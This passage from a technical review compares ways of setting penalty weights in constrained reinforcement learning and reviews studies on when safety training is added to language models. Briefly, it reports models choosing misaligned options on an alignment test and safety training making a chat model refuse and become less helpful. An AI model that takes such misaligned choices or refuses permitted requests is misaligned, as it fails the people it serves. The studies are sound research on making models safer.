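| Point, goal | return 21.8, cost 22.0 | 6.4, 25.1 | 23.8, 23.7 |
| Car, goal | 27.7, 26.8 | 6.2, 24.6 | 27.1, 24.0 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 607, 22.6 | 1,579, 21.4 | 1,692, 7.1 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 1,841, 24.6 | 2,798, 24.2 | 2,008, 15.5 |

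CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, and its return was usually among the highest. On HalfCheetah, however, PID's return was 39% higher than CSPO's within the same limit.

To measure oscillation more directly, Belouadah and colleagues counted how many epochs each agent needed to get back under the limit after a violation. On HalfCheetah, CSPO took 4.2 epochs where the cost was least sensitive to the policy and 7.5 where it was most sensitive. On a simulated humanoid, it took 2.3 and 6.2 epochs, respectively. The agents kept roughly the same return while they recovered.

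PID earned less than a third of the basic multiplier's return on the two goal tasks. Stooke and colleagues found high returns with PID on similar tasks, but they had tuned the gains by hand for their own version of PPO, which used a larger network with a memory. The ALaM paper also cites an empirical study by Spoor and colleagues (2025) for the observation that PID frequently fails to beat the basic rule in practice. The evidence suggests that PID can work well, but that gains that work well in one set-up may work poorly in another.

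### A second weight that never falls

The basic rule lowers λ as soon as the agent is safely below the limit. The reward then has more influence, so the agent may drift back over the limit. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) adds a second penalty whose weight cannot fall.

SGPC works with algorithms that learn from stored experience. For each state in a training batch, the cost critic predicts the future cost of the agent's chosen action. If the prediction is over the limit, SGPC does the following:

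1. It generates a number of small random changes to the action, 15 for walking robots and 63 for navigation tasks.
2. It scores each change by the predicted excess cost plus a charge for the size of the change, and also scores the original action.
3. If one of the changes has the best score, it trains the policy towards that altered action.
4. It increases μ, the weight on this extra pull, in proportion to the size of the change.

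When no change is needed, the pull is zero but μ keeps its value. If the policy later becomes unsafe, the pull immediately returns at full strength, whereas λ would have to build up again. The altered actions are only training targets, and the robot still carries out the policy's original actions, so SGPC cannot prevent an unsafe action during training.

Liu and colleagues used a limit of 25 and tested each method for 500 episodes after training, spread over five seeds. These are the results with SAC:

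| Task | Basic multiplier | PID | SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | return 921, cost 27.1 | 1,608, 17.1 | 2,831, 1.5 |
| Ant, speed limit | 1,331, 22.1 | 1,618, 27.9 | 2,886, 7.0 |
| Point, goal | 20.6, 21.3 | 26.2, 26.5 | 25.6, 12.6 |
| Car, goal | 34.8, 25.9 | 34.8, 23.1 | 31.8, 13.0 |
| Point, buttons | 32.6, 26.9 | 33.2, 22.0 | 29.4, 14.4 |

On the two walking robots, SGPC gave much higher returns at much lower cost. On Walker2d, the standard deviation of cost between test episodes also fell from 36.9 with the basic multiplier to 3.1. (This measures how consistent the final policies are. The swings during training appear only in the learning curves, where SGPC's were visibly smaller.)

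On the navigation tasks, SGPC used only about half of the permitted cost, and on two of them it had the lowest return of the three methods. A pull that never weakens may keep the agent further from the limit than necessary. With TD3 and a stricter limit of 5, the gain on the Point robot's goal task was small. SGPC had a return of 22.1 at a cost of 3.0, compared with 22.7 at 4.1 for the basic multiplier.

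PID did well on the Point robot's goal task here, although it had failed on a similar task with PPO. The base algorithm and its settings can evidently matter as much as the rule for setting λ.

### Would a well-chosen fixed weight do as well?

A fixed penalty weight λ cannot oscillate, but it may leave some of the permitted cost unused. In the made-up example of the robot among the hazards, cutting through earns 20 at a cost of 60, and the detour earns 15 at a cost of 10. With λ fixed at 0.5, the robot takes the detour in every episode. If λ instead adapts to a cost limit of 25, it falls while the robot takes the detour. Once λ drops below 0.1, the robot switches to cutting through, and λ rises until the robot switches back.

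Each epoch of cutting through raises λ by 35β and each epoch of detours lowers it by 15β, so over time the robot cuts through in three epochs out of ten, which puts its average exactly at the limit. It earns 10% more than with the fixed weight, but it is far over the limit in 30% of epochs. That is better only if the limit applies to the average over training rather than to every policy used during training.

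The main difficulty with a fixed weight λ is finding it, since the best value can differ widely between environments, as it did in Ma and colleagues' gridworlds. It also depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, λ must be ten times larger to have the same effect.

A fixed weight can still beat an adaptive one. Belouadah and colleagues also tested P3O, which applies a fixed penalty of 20 for each unit of cost above the limit and none below it. On Hopper, it reached a return of 1,255 at a cost of 24.4, about twice the basic multiplier's return. The comparison is rough because a plain fixed weight would also penalize cost within the limit.

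### What the designer still has to choose

Each adaptive rule replaces the choice of a penalty weight with other choices. These are the main ones, with the values used in the experiments:

| Rule | Settings left to the designer |
|---|---|
| Basic multiplier | starting λ (0.001), learning rate β (0.035) |
| PID | three gains (0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 in Zhang and colleagues' tests), smoothing, maximum λ |
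| ADRC | two gains (0.1 and 0.01), speed of tightening c_r |
| ALaM | multiplier learning rate, time between updates, growth rate and maximum of ρ |
| CSPO | α (0.85 for walking robots, 0.3 for navigation), starting λ, β |
| SGPC | size and number of random changes, share of the extra pull in the policy's training |

ADRC's results depend heavily on some of these settings, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to avoid fragile tuning and its disturbance estimator does adjust itself during training. With PPO, when Car had to push a box, raising one gain from 0.1 to 1 increased the share of episodes over the limit from 16% to 86%, compared with 46% for the basic multiplier. The speed of tightening also mattered. On Racecar's goal task, the rate was 33% at c_r = 0.1 and 63% at 0.25.

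The length of the unplanned ramp depends on λ's starting value and learning rate. If λ starts at 0 and gains 1 per epoch, it reaches a balance point of 8 in eight epochs. Making the rewards ten times larger raises the balance point to 80, so the same ramp takes 80 epochs.

Stooke and colleagues address this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gives the two equal influence. A PI-controlled Point robot then learned in nearly the same way whether its rewards were a tenth or ten times their usual size. The rescaling also makes λ = 1 a natural starting value, though they started at 0 in their tests. For a novice, 0 is probably safer, because a penalty with as much influence as the reward could teach it to stand still.

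None of these rules delays the penalty until the agent has mastered its task. A designer who wants that delay has to add a trigger, for example by holding λ at zero until the task reward levels off and then starting the controller. Another option is to loosen the limit early in training, which slows the rise of λ. Shperberg and colleagues got higher returns this way from PPO-Lagrangian, which already has an adaptive multiplier. This result and the ADRC ablation suggest that a schedule is useful alongside adaptation.

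It is unclear whether an adaptive multiplier beats a planned ramp. None of the experiments with PID, ADRC, ALaM, CSPO or SGPC used a planned ramp of λ as a baseline, and Freitag and colleagues did not compare their ramp with an adaptive multiplier. A fair test would start both penalties at the same point in training, after the agent had learned the task, and end the ramp at the average weight where the adaptive multiplier settled. The ramp would have an advantage because its final weight would come from the adaptive run, so even if the ramp did better, the adaptive rule would still be useful for finding that weight.

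## Can the schedule change the final policy, or only the path to it?

If two schedules end with the same penalty weight or cost limit, a perfect optimiser reaches an equally good result under both. But real agents update their networks in small steps, using experience from their current behaviour, so the schedule can determine which policy they end up with.

### Why order would not matter to a perfect optimiser

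A CMDP looks like a hard problem because the effect of one action depends on all the later ones. It becomes simpler if we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state:

$$x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, uses such frequencies to turn a CMDP with finitely many states into a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

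$$\max_{x\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s'$$

μ is the probability of starting in a state, and P is the probability of moving to it. The second line ensures the agent enters each state as often as it acts there. We recover the policy by dividing each x(s,a) by the total for its state.

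In a linear programme, every local optimum is also a global optimum. Suppose two policies are within the limit, with returns of 4 and 6. Moving the frequencies a tenth of the way from the first to the second raises the return to 4.2 without exceeding the limit. A small change can therefore always improve the worse policy, and any optimiser that finds such changes reaches the best value from any starting point.

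Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove a related result that also covers continuous states and actions. For any penalty weight λ, define

$$g(\lambda)=\max_\pi\;\big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big]$$

This value is never below the best return within the limit. The theorem is that the lowest value of g equals that best return, so there is no gap between the penalised and constrained problems. It requires bounded rewards, at least one policy strictly within the limit, and the freedom to choose any policy, including randomised ones.

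A neural network can only approximate that free choice. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, and rewards and costs per step are at most 1, the gap is at most about (1 + λ)ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and an optimal λ of 0.15, this bound is 1.15, compared with a highest possible return of 100.

The proof that training reaches this value makes the stronger assumption that, at every λ, the learning algorithm finds a policy within some small δ of the best one. The novice that learns to idle at λ = 1 violates this assumption, so although the theorem shows that a good solution exists, it doesn't guarantee that this learner will reach it.

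### A smooth ramp can still cause a sudden change

Suppose an agent has three policies available. The fast one has a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, the careful one has a reward of 4 and a cost of 10, and idling has a reward and cost of 0. The cost limit is 25.

| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Fast | Fast | Fast or careful | Careful | Careful or idle |
| Penalised return | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
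| g(λ), the penalised return plus 25λ | 10 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 7 | 10 |

The lowest value of g is 6.25. The agent can earn exactly that by using the fast policy in 37.5% of episodes and the careful one in 62.5%, with an average cost of 25. So there is no gap, as the theorem implies.

As with the robot among the hazards, no fixed λ produces this mixture. Even if λ rises slowly, a perfect optimiser's cost drops suddenly from 50 to 10 when λ passes 0.15.

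At λ = 0.15, the fast policy, the careful policy and every mixture of the two score 2.5. Switching between them gains nothing, so an agent can keep driving fast if λ rose to 0.15, or stay careful if λ fell to 0.15. For a perfect optimiser, the path can therefore decide the outcome only at such a tie. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that ties matter because, when the best policy within the limit has to be random, the right λ also makes some non-random policies score equally well, and those don't solve the original problem.

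The mixture may also be unavailable. If the agent has to pick one of the three policies and stick to it, the most it can earn within the limit is 4, by being careful. The lowest value of g is still 6.25, which leaves a gap of 2.25. TD3 trains non-random policies like this. A gap can also appear when the agent has to meet the limit in the worst of several possible environments, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with an example.

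### How randomness smooths the change

SAC's bonus for varied actions softens the jump. If the agent gets a bonus equal to the entropy of its choice (a measure of how random the choice is), the probability of each policy becomes proportional to e raised to its penalised return. In the example, the share of fast driving then changes continuously with λ:

| λ | Fast | Careful | Idle | Average cost |
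|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 88% | 12% | 1% | 45 |
| 0.16 | 38% | 57% | 5% | 25 |
| 0.20 | 11% | 79% | 11% | 13 |

A fixed weight of 0.16 now gives nearly the right mixture, with a reward of 6.1. The change is still steep, and a smaller bonus would make it steeper.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses such a bonus and proves that, for its method, the starting point does not affect the final policy. The method calculates a new multiplier from each batch of experience, with an extra term that keeps the multiplier from changing abruptly. The policy and the multiplier converge to the same pair of values from any starting policy that gives every action some probability.

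The proof assumes increasingly accurate updates, weak feedback between policy and multiplier, and a finite problem in which the agent may start in any state. The guarantee fails if a small change in the policy moves the multiplier a lot and the multiplier in turn moves the policy a lot. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks. The final policy can also differ somewhat from the best policy within the limit. It matches exactly only if the designer sets one parameter using the optimal multiplier, which is normally unknown.

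### The final policy can depend on when training stops

With an adaptive multiplier, there may be no final policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in another place between them. The solution is to choose at random between the two available moves at every step.

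Each of the two regions has a weight that rises when the agent spends too little time there. While both weights are below 1, the best policy is to return to the middle as often as possible. Once one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the best policy is to stay in the region with the higher weight forever. When both equal 1, all policies are equally good. The agent therefore keeps switching between policies that each fail the requirements, although its average behavior over time meets them.

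Adaptive multipliers often cause oscillation, but better damping can't fix this form of it, because no fixed pair of weights singles out the right policy. Two identical runs that stop at different times can end with opposite policies. In one of the paper's tests, a weight passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy did not switch until about 8,000 rollouts later.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by giving the agent the current weights as an input. The agent learns what to do for every combination of weights. The weights continue to change after training, so the agent keeps switching at the right rate. Another option is to save policies from throughout training and pick one at random for each episode. Both methods meet the limit on average but not in every episode.

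### A toy problem in which the path decides

So far the optimiser could always find the best policy for the current λ. Yang uses a problem with a single number x to show what happens when it can't. The aim is to minimise f(x) while keeping c(x) at or below zero:

$$f(x)=\frac{(x-\pi)^2}{50},\qquad c(x)=-5\cos x\le 0$$

Without the constraint, the best point is x = π, but c(π) is 5, so π is not allowed. The allowed points form intervals of length π, separated by forbidden gaps of the same length. The best allowed points are π/2 and 3π/2, where f is about 0.05.

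Suppose a search starts at x = 50 and moves downhill in small steps. It begins in the allowed interval from 48.7 to 51.8 and slides left until it reaches the lower edge, x_b. If the multiplier reacts quickly enough, it stops the search there. The slope of f at that point is (x_b − π)/25 and the slope of c is −5, so the two forces balance when

$$\lambda=\frac{x_b-\pi}{125}\approx 0.364$$

The search is now at a safe point where f is 41.5, more than 800 times its value at the best allowed points. The multiplier is 29 times the value needed at 3π/2. In Yang's test, the ordinary Lagrangian method got stuck at a safe but poor point in this way, while the self-paced version first found the unconstrained optimum and then moved to one of the best allowed points.

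How fast the multiplier grows also matters. In the right half of each gap, the penalty pushes x back to the right, but in the left half it pushes x on towards the next interval. If the multiplier grows slowly, the search may get past the middle of several gaps before the penalty is strong enough to stop it.

Loosening the limit works because it joins the separate intervals. If c(x) may be as high as 5, every x is allowed and nothing stops the search before π. Tightening the limit then moves the nearest allowed point on the right a little at a time:

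| Upper limit on c(x) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest allowed x at or above π | 3.14 | 3.79 | 4.30 | 4.51 | 4.71 |

But the first limit has to be loose enough not to block the search. A limit of 4 already creates narrow forbidden gaps around π, 3π, 5π and so on, and a search from x = 50 could get stuck at the edge of the first gap it reaches.

The same problem can separate the effect of a delay from that of a gradual rise. Fix the final penalty weight at 0.4 and minimise f(x) + λc(x) by small downhill steps from x = 50:

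| How λ reaches 0.4 | Final x | Final f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight from the start | 49.1 | 42.2 |
| Abrupt switch once x is close to π | 6.2 | 0.19 |
| Slow ramp once x is close to π | 6.2 | 0.19 |

All three searches end with the same objective, and they differ only because of the delay. The ramp has no added effect here because x has no skill to lose during the search. A robot might lose a skill, as the robots in PACT did, and would then restart its search from a much worse point.

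### What makes the path matter

The toy search fails because it only compares x with points very close to it. Most deep reinforcement learning also searches locally, since each update changes the network slightly in the direction that seems to help.

The safe region also has to be in separate pieces. In the space of all random policies, it is always connected, because any mixture of two policies within the limit is also within the limit. The pieces appear when a network can't represent the mixture. Suppose a robot can pass a hazard on the left or on the right. Choosing a side at random is safe. But many networks output an average action with some random variation around it, as Paternain and colleagues point out. To change gradually from left to right, such a policy must pass through a stage where it mostly drives straight into the hazard.

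Safe regions can also be separate because the limit applies at every moment rather than on average. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) mentions certain linear control systems as an example. The paper builds on SafeOpt, which begins with a safe controller and tests only settings it can show to be safe. SafeOpt can find the best setting in the region where it starts, but it never crosses an unsafe gap to reach a better one.

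A stricter limit can create such gaps. In one problem in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022), three of the four local optima lay in one connected safe region under a looser limit, but all four were in separate regions under a stricter one. One evolutionary algorithm still found the global optimum when it started with points at two of the local optima, so starting points in several safe regions can make up for the gaps between them.

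The path also matters only if exploration is too limited to cross the gap. A search that sometimes tried distant points would eventually leave x = 49 for a better interval. GoSafe does something similar without accepting failures. It learns which states a backup controller can rescue the robot from, then tries distant settings and hands over to the backup if the robot is about to leave those states. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, it finds the best safe setting while avoiding failures with high probability. They tested it on a real rotating pendulum. With such a backup controller, a designer can keep the limit strict and still escape a poor region.

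Damping the multiplier better does not help a search escape a wrong solution. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* adds a squared penalty that makes the objective curve upwards near a solution, which steadies training there. In the toy problem, a squared penalty of strength 1 would raise the curvature on the unsafe side of x_b from 0.04 to about 25, making the wrong solution even harder for the search to leave. The paper's guarantee of optimality assumes that each policy update finds the best policy for the current multipliers, an assumption that rules out such traps.

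### When learning the task first leads to the wrong place

In Yang's problem, a search that goes to the unconstrained optimum first does so well because that optimum lies right between the two best allowed points. If the unconstrained optimum lies beside a poor safe region instead, learning the task first does harm.

A hypothetical mixing machine has one setting, its speed. The reward rises from 0 at speed 0 to 6 at speed 4 and 10 at speed 9, then falls to 1 at speed 12 because the product spoils. The machine shakes between speeds 4 and 12. The cost of this shaking is 4 at speed 8 and falls by 1 for each unit of speed in either direction. The final penalty weight is 4.

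With the full penalty from the start, a local search speeds the machine up from 0 and stops at 4, where the shaking begins. It earns 6 at no cost. If it learns the task first, it goes to speed 9, and then the penalty arrives:

| Speed | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 6 | 9.2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Cost | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward − 4 × cost | 6 | −6.8 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

From speed 9, slowing down makes the score worse and speeding up makes it better, so the search ends at speed 12 with a reward of 1. Raising λ gradually gives the same result, however slow the ramp. The machine stays at speed 9 until λ passes 3, then speeds up to 12.

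The agents that learned to cross the river and then could not find the detour were probably in a similar position, as was Yang's simulated car at 5 metres per second. Designers rarely know in advance which case applies, but they can train one agent under each order and compare the agents' scores once both have settled under the same final weight or limit.

### How often do real agents end up in different places?

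One large experiment suggests that the path makes little difference on some standard tasks. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10. For each cost limit, they then compared the most suitable fixed weight with the basic adaptive multiplier, which normally starts near zero and has to climb. The table gives the average return and cost over the last 5% of training for the Point robot, from ten runs each:

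| Task | Limit | Fixed weight throughout | Adaptive multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | return 43.4, cost 3.9 | 42.4, 9.6 |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8, 25.5 | 22.8, 25.5 |
| Buttons | 10 | 0.3, 11.4 | 0.5, 7.8 |
| Buttons | 25 | 3.8, 14.1 | 5.6, 26.7 |
| Pushing | 10 | 0.9, 11.9 | 0.6, 8.9 |
| Pushing | 25 | 5.0, 28.1 | 4.4, 25.4 |

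The returns are close in nearly every row, and the largest gap, on the circle task, is well within the variation between runs. The limit mattered far more than how the weight reached its final value. Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the adaptive agent's return by about 70% on the goal task, but did not reduce it on the circle task.

Similar results don't prove that both agents found the best policy, because both may have got stuck on the same suboptimal one. With the button task's limit at 10, both earned almost nothing, and neither had time to learn the task without a safety term first. But on harder versions of three of these tasks, CLiC's loose early limits raised PPO-Lagrangian's final returns.

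## What happens when moral norms or safety training are added late to agents and language models?

Late safety training usually changes a language model's behaviour without destroying its skills, though it can make the model less helpful. The best time to add it varies between experiments, and none of them tests whether the change should be gradual.

### How a norm differs from a cost

Norms are harder to turn into numbers than the hazards in the robot experiments, where a robot is either inside a hazard or outside it.

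Whether an action breaks a norm can depend on the context. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a program that translates the current state and the applicable norms into logical statements. A theorem prover then determines whether the agent deserves a punishment. Some norms also require action. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the example of a duty to pull people out of the water as fast as possible. An agent that stands still to avoid a collision penalty breaks this duty.

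A norm may also conflict with the task much of the time. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chat model to be both helpful and harmless, aims they consider to be in conflict in most scenarios. For example, a model that refuses to answer does no harm but doesn't help the user.

Finally, a norm often has no measured limit. Dai and colleagues relied on paid annotators, whose agreement rate on safety was only 67%, to judge how harmful an answer was. A cost model trained on such judgements can make odd mistakes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Safe RLHF* cost model rated one refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

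It isn't clear that a norm should be a limit. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes that researchers often treat norms as binding at all times, whereas ethics may allow compromises between objectives. A norm that allows compromises resembles a penalty more than a constraint.

### From selfish play to a moral reward

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, taught a language model to play a game selfishly and then switched it to a moral reward. The game was the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. These are the points from one round:

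| The agent's choice | Own points if the opponent cooperates | Own points if the opponent defects | Joint points if the opponent cooperates | Joint points if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the opponent does, defecting earns the agent 1 more point in that round and costs the pair 2.

The agent was Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model. Its prompt contained the points table and both players' previous moves, with the neutral names "action1" and "action2" for the choices. The agent played against either a second learning model or tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the agent's previous move.

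Tennant and colleagues trained an agent on its own points for the first 500 of 1,000 episodes, then abruptly switched to one of two moral rewards for the other 500. The deontological reward was −3 for defecting against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The utilitarian reward was the two players' combined points.

With either moral reward, the agent unlearned the selfish strategy "to some extent", but by the end of training it cooperated less than agents trained on the moral reward throughout. Those agents had twice as many episodes of moral training, so the selfish start may not be the reason for the difference. In later tests, the agents that started selfishly played much like those trained only on the moral reward.

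Like the robots in PACT, this agent lost its original reward at the switch. But the experiment provides little evidence about task collapse, because the researchers wanted to remove the selfish strategy. The only other skill the agent needed was to answer with one of two permitted words, and the researchers kept a penalty of −6 for any other answer throughout.

Tennant and colleagues trained an agent with both its own points as a reward and a moral penalty, starting from the first episode. The agent learned not to defect against a cooperator but still defected about half the time overall. They did not test keeping the points and adding the penalty later, which would match the robot experiments more closely.

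### Did the change carry over to other games?

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned something more general by having them play four other two-player games, with new names for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. They measured regret, the gap between the best possible moral reward and the reward the agent received.

The deontological norm carried over well, and agents trained on it almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games. Agents trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated almost regardless of the game, which lowered the joint score in a game where the best joint outcome required defection. They may have learned this because, in the training game's points table, cooperating always raises the joint score by 2, so they could earn the full reward without comparing payoffs.

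It is less clear how well the change carried over for agents that started out selfish. Tennant and colleagues report more regret for agents whose training was not purely moral, which seems to include these initially selfish agents.

Some of what carried over may also have been a habit of choosing certain words. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the agents' behaviour changed. The agents also tended to choose the same actions on unrelated prompts with no points table.

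### When should safety data enter pretraining?

Language models first learn from a huge body of text in a stage called pretraining. Developers usually add most safety training afterwards, but they can also put safety data into the pretraining text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to add this data, using models with 1.7 billion parameters and a budget of 600 billion tokens.

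Before the starting point, each model trained only on safe text. After it, the training text also included three kinds of safety data:

- harmful passages, rewritten to explain why the content is dangerous
- conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request
- harmful passages with a special marker inserted at random positions

A method called SafeBeam uses the marker to generate text more safely. It writes several continuations at once and drops those after which the model is most likely to produce the marker.

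The safety data started after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout and never received the safety data. The capability scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Start of safety data | Tokens before the start | Average of seven tests | School maths (GSM8K) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 37.2 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| 20% | 120 billion | 36.7 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
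| 60% | 360 billion | 35.6 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Never | 600 billion | 36.1 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

Introducing safety data earlier did not lower capability, and the model that had it from the start scored highest on average. The averages differ only slightly, so they are better evidence against a large loss of capability than for a gain.

Sam and colleagues measured robustness by the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. They tested each model after pretraining, after instruction training, and again after training on harmless maths problems, which can weaken safety. The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models after pretraining and instruction training, and starting at 20% was best after the maths training. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best at all three stages, probably because the model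 had longer to learn what the marker meant. However, SafeBeam worked better with a start at 20% or 60% against an automated attack that adds an optimised string to the request.

### Does this contradict learning the task first?

The results weaken the case for teaching competence first, at least for language models. If early safety training interfered with basic learning, the models that started it earliest should have been less capable, but they were not. The safety results do somewhat support a short delay. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model that already understands language may absorb safety data more deeply, but they did not test this explanation.

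The contrast with robots makes sense because this experiment changes the training data rather than a penalty weight. A heavily penalized robot can earn more reward by giving up, but a language model in pretraining can't opt out, because it has to predict the next token whatever the text is about. A rewritten passage about a dangerous chemical still teaches the model grammar and chemistry.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, because an earlier start means more safety data. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, since more data did not always make the models safer. But the same pattern would appear if a moderate amount of safety data worked best, whatever the timing. A clearer test would give every model the same number of safety documents but vary when they are introduced.

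Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, come closer to this. They wrote synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well, then added them to the training of models with 6.9 billion parameters. One model was trained on 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread over all 550 billion tokens of its training. Two others were trained on about 500 million each, spread through the last 50 billion tokens for one model and concentrated in an extra 1 billion at the end for the other. Half of that extra billion repeated earlier material.

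After identical post-training, the model trained on the documents throughout chose the misaligned option in 13.2% of test questions, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only at the very end. The late start achieved nearly the same result with about a tenth of the documents. Average capability was 0.49 without the documents, 0.45 with them throughout, and 0.47 in both late versions.

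The two late versions come closest here to comparing a low concentration of the documents with a high one. The documents made up about 1% of the training text in one version and half of it in the other, yet average capability was the same. Neither version increased that share gradually, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training runs. Their test is also simple, with only two possible answers to each question.

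### Helpfulness first or harmlessness first?

After pretraining, developers can train a model for helpfulness and harmlessness in either order. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, prove that the order makes no difference to an ideal learner. If r is the helpfulness of answer y to prompt x, g is its safety, and β sets how strongly the model stays near its original version, the best model is

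$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda\,g(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Each stage multiplies the original probabilities by one of these factors, and multiplication gives the same result in any order. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a risky question. Training for helpfulness multiplies their probabilities by 4, 2 and 0.5, and training for safety multiplies them by 0.1, 2 and 2. After rescaling, the probabilities are:

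| | Detailed and harmful | Careful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| After helpfulness only | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| After safety only | 3% | 48% | 48% |
| After both, in either order | 10% | 72% | 18% |

The halfway models are very different, but the final one is the same.

Wachi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains directly on pairs of answers, making the one people preferred more likely relative to the other. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often the trained model won, first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness. A smaller β/λ lets the second stage move the model further:

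| β/λ | Helpfulness first | Harmlessness first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 62.7%, 79.3% | 42.8%, 69.6% |
| 0.025 | 68.5%, 80.5% | 63.8%, 76.1% |
| 0.05 | 72.2%, 69.7% | 67.2%, 73.8% |
| 0.1 | 73.1%, 57.2% | 67.2%, 80.7% |

(The paper labels the last harmlessness-first result 0.05 as well, evidently by mistake.)

The two orders gave broadly comparable models, except at the 0.01 setting, where the model trained for harmlessness first ended up less helpful than the original model, even though it trained for helpfulness last. Wachi and colleagues suspect that the network could not represent the ideal solution or that DPO failed to find it. The comparison is also uneven, because the first stage used β = 0.1 for helpfulness but β = 0.01 for harmlessness.

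They also found that they could adjust the strength of safety training afterwards by averaging the weights of the helpful model with those of a version that had gone through strong safety training. With the safer version making up three quarters of the average, the resulting model won 76.4% of comparisons on helpfulness and 76.8% on harmlessness. None of the models in the table did that well on both.

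### What the second stage can undo

Newer experiments suggest that order matters more when the two objectives conflict. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) applied DPO in both orders to several sets of preferences. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, adding harmlessness training after helpfulness training reduced the model's accuracy at picking the more helpful answer from 67.3% to 57.4%. When harmlessness training came first, accuracy on harmlessness stayed at 95.9% after helpfulness training. The harmlessness signal in this dataset was unusually strong, which may explain why that accuracy didn't fall.

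On another dataset, where the objectives were following instructions and being honest, neither training order caused forgetting. Training on instructions alone gave the model 84.3% accuracy on honesty, so the objectives supported each other.

*OrthAlign* (2025) tries to keep the updates for harmlessness and helpfulness from interfering with each other. When the model learned harmlessness first, it gave harmless answers 88.1% of the time and won 71.1% of comparisons on helpfulness. When it learned helpfulness first, the figures were 92.7% and 61.9%. The averages differ by only about two points, but the model did better on each objective when it learned that objective last. The order can therefore matter to a developer who cares more about one objective, even when the averages are close.

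Models trained to reason through hard problems have a similar difficulty. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes how reasoning training can weaken a model's earlier safety training, and how restoring safety can then reduce its reasoning ability. But this second loss is avoidable. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports safety training that preserved performance in maths, coding and general knowledge in reasoning models, including one with 671 billion parameters. The training data included harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The paper did not compare different orders of safety and reasoning training, so it shows that late safety training can work at this scale, but does not show that training late is best.

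### Can a multiplier balance the two?

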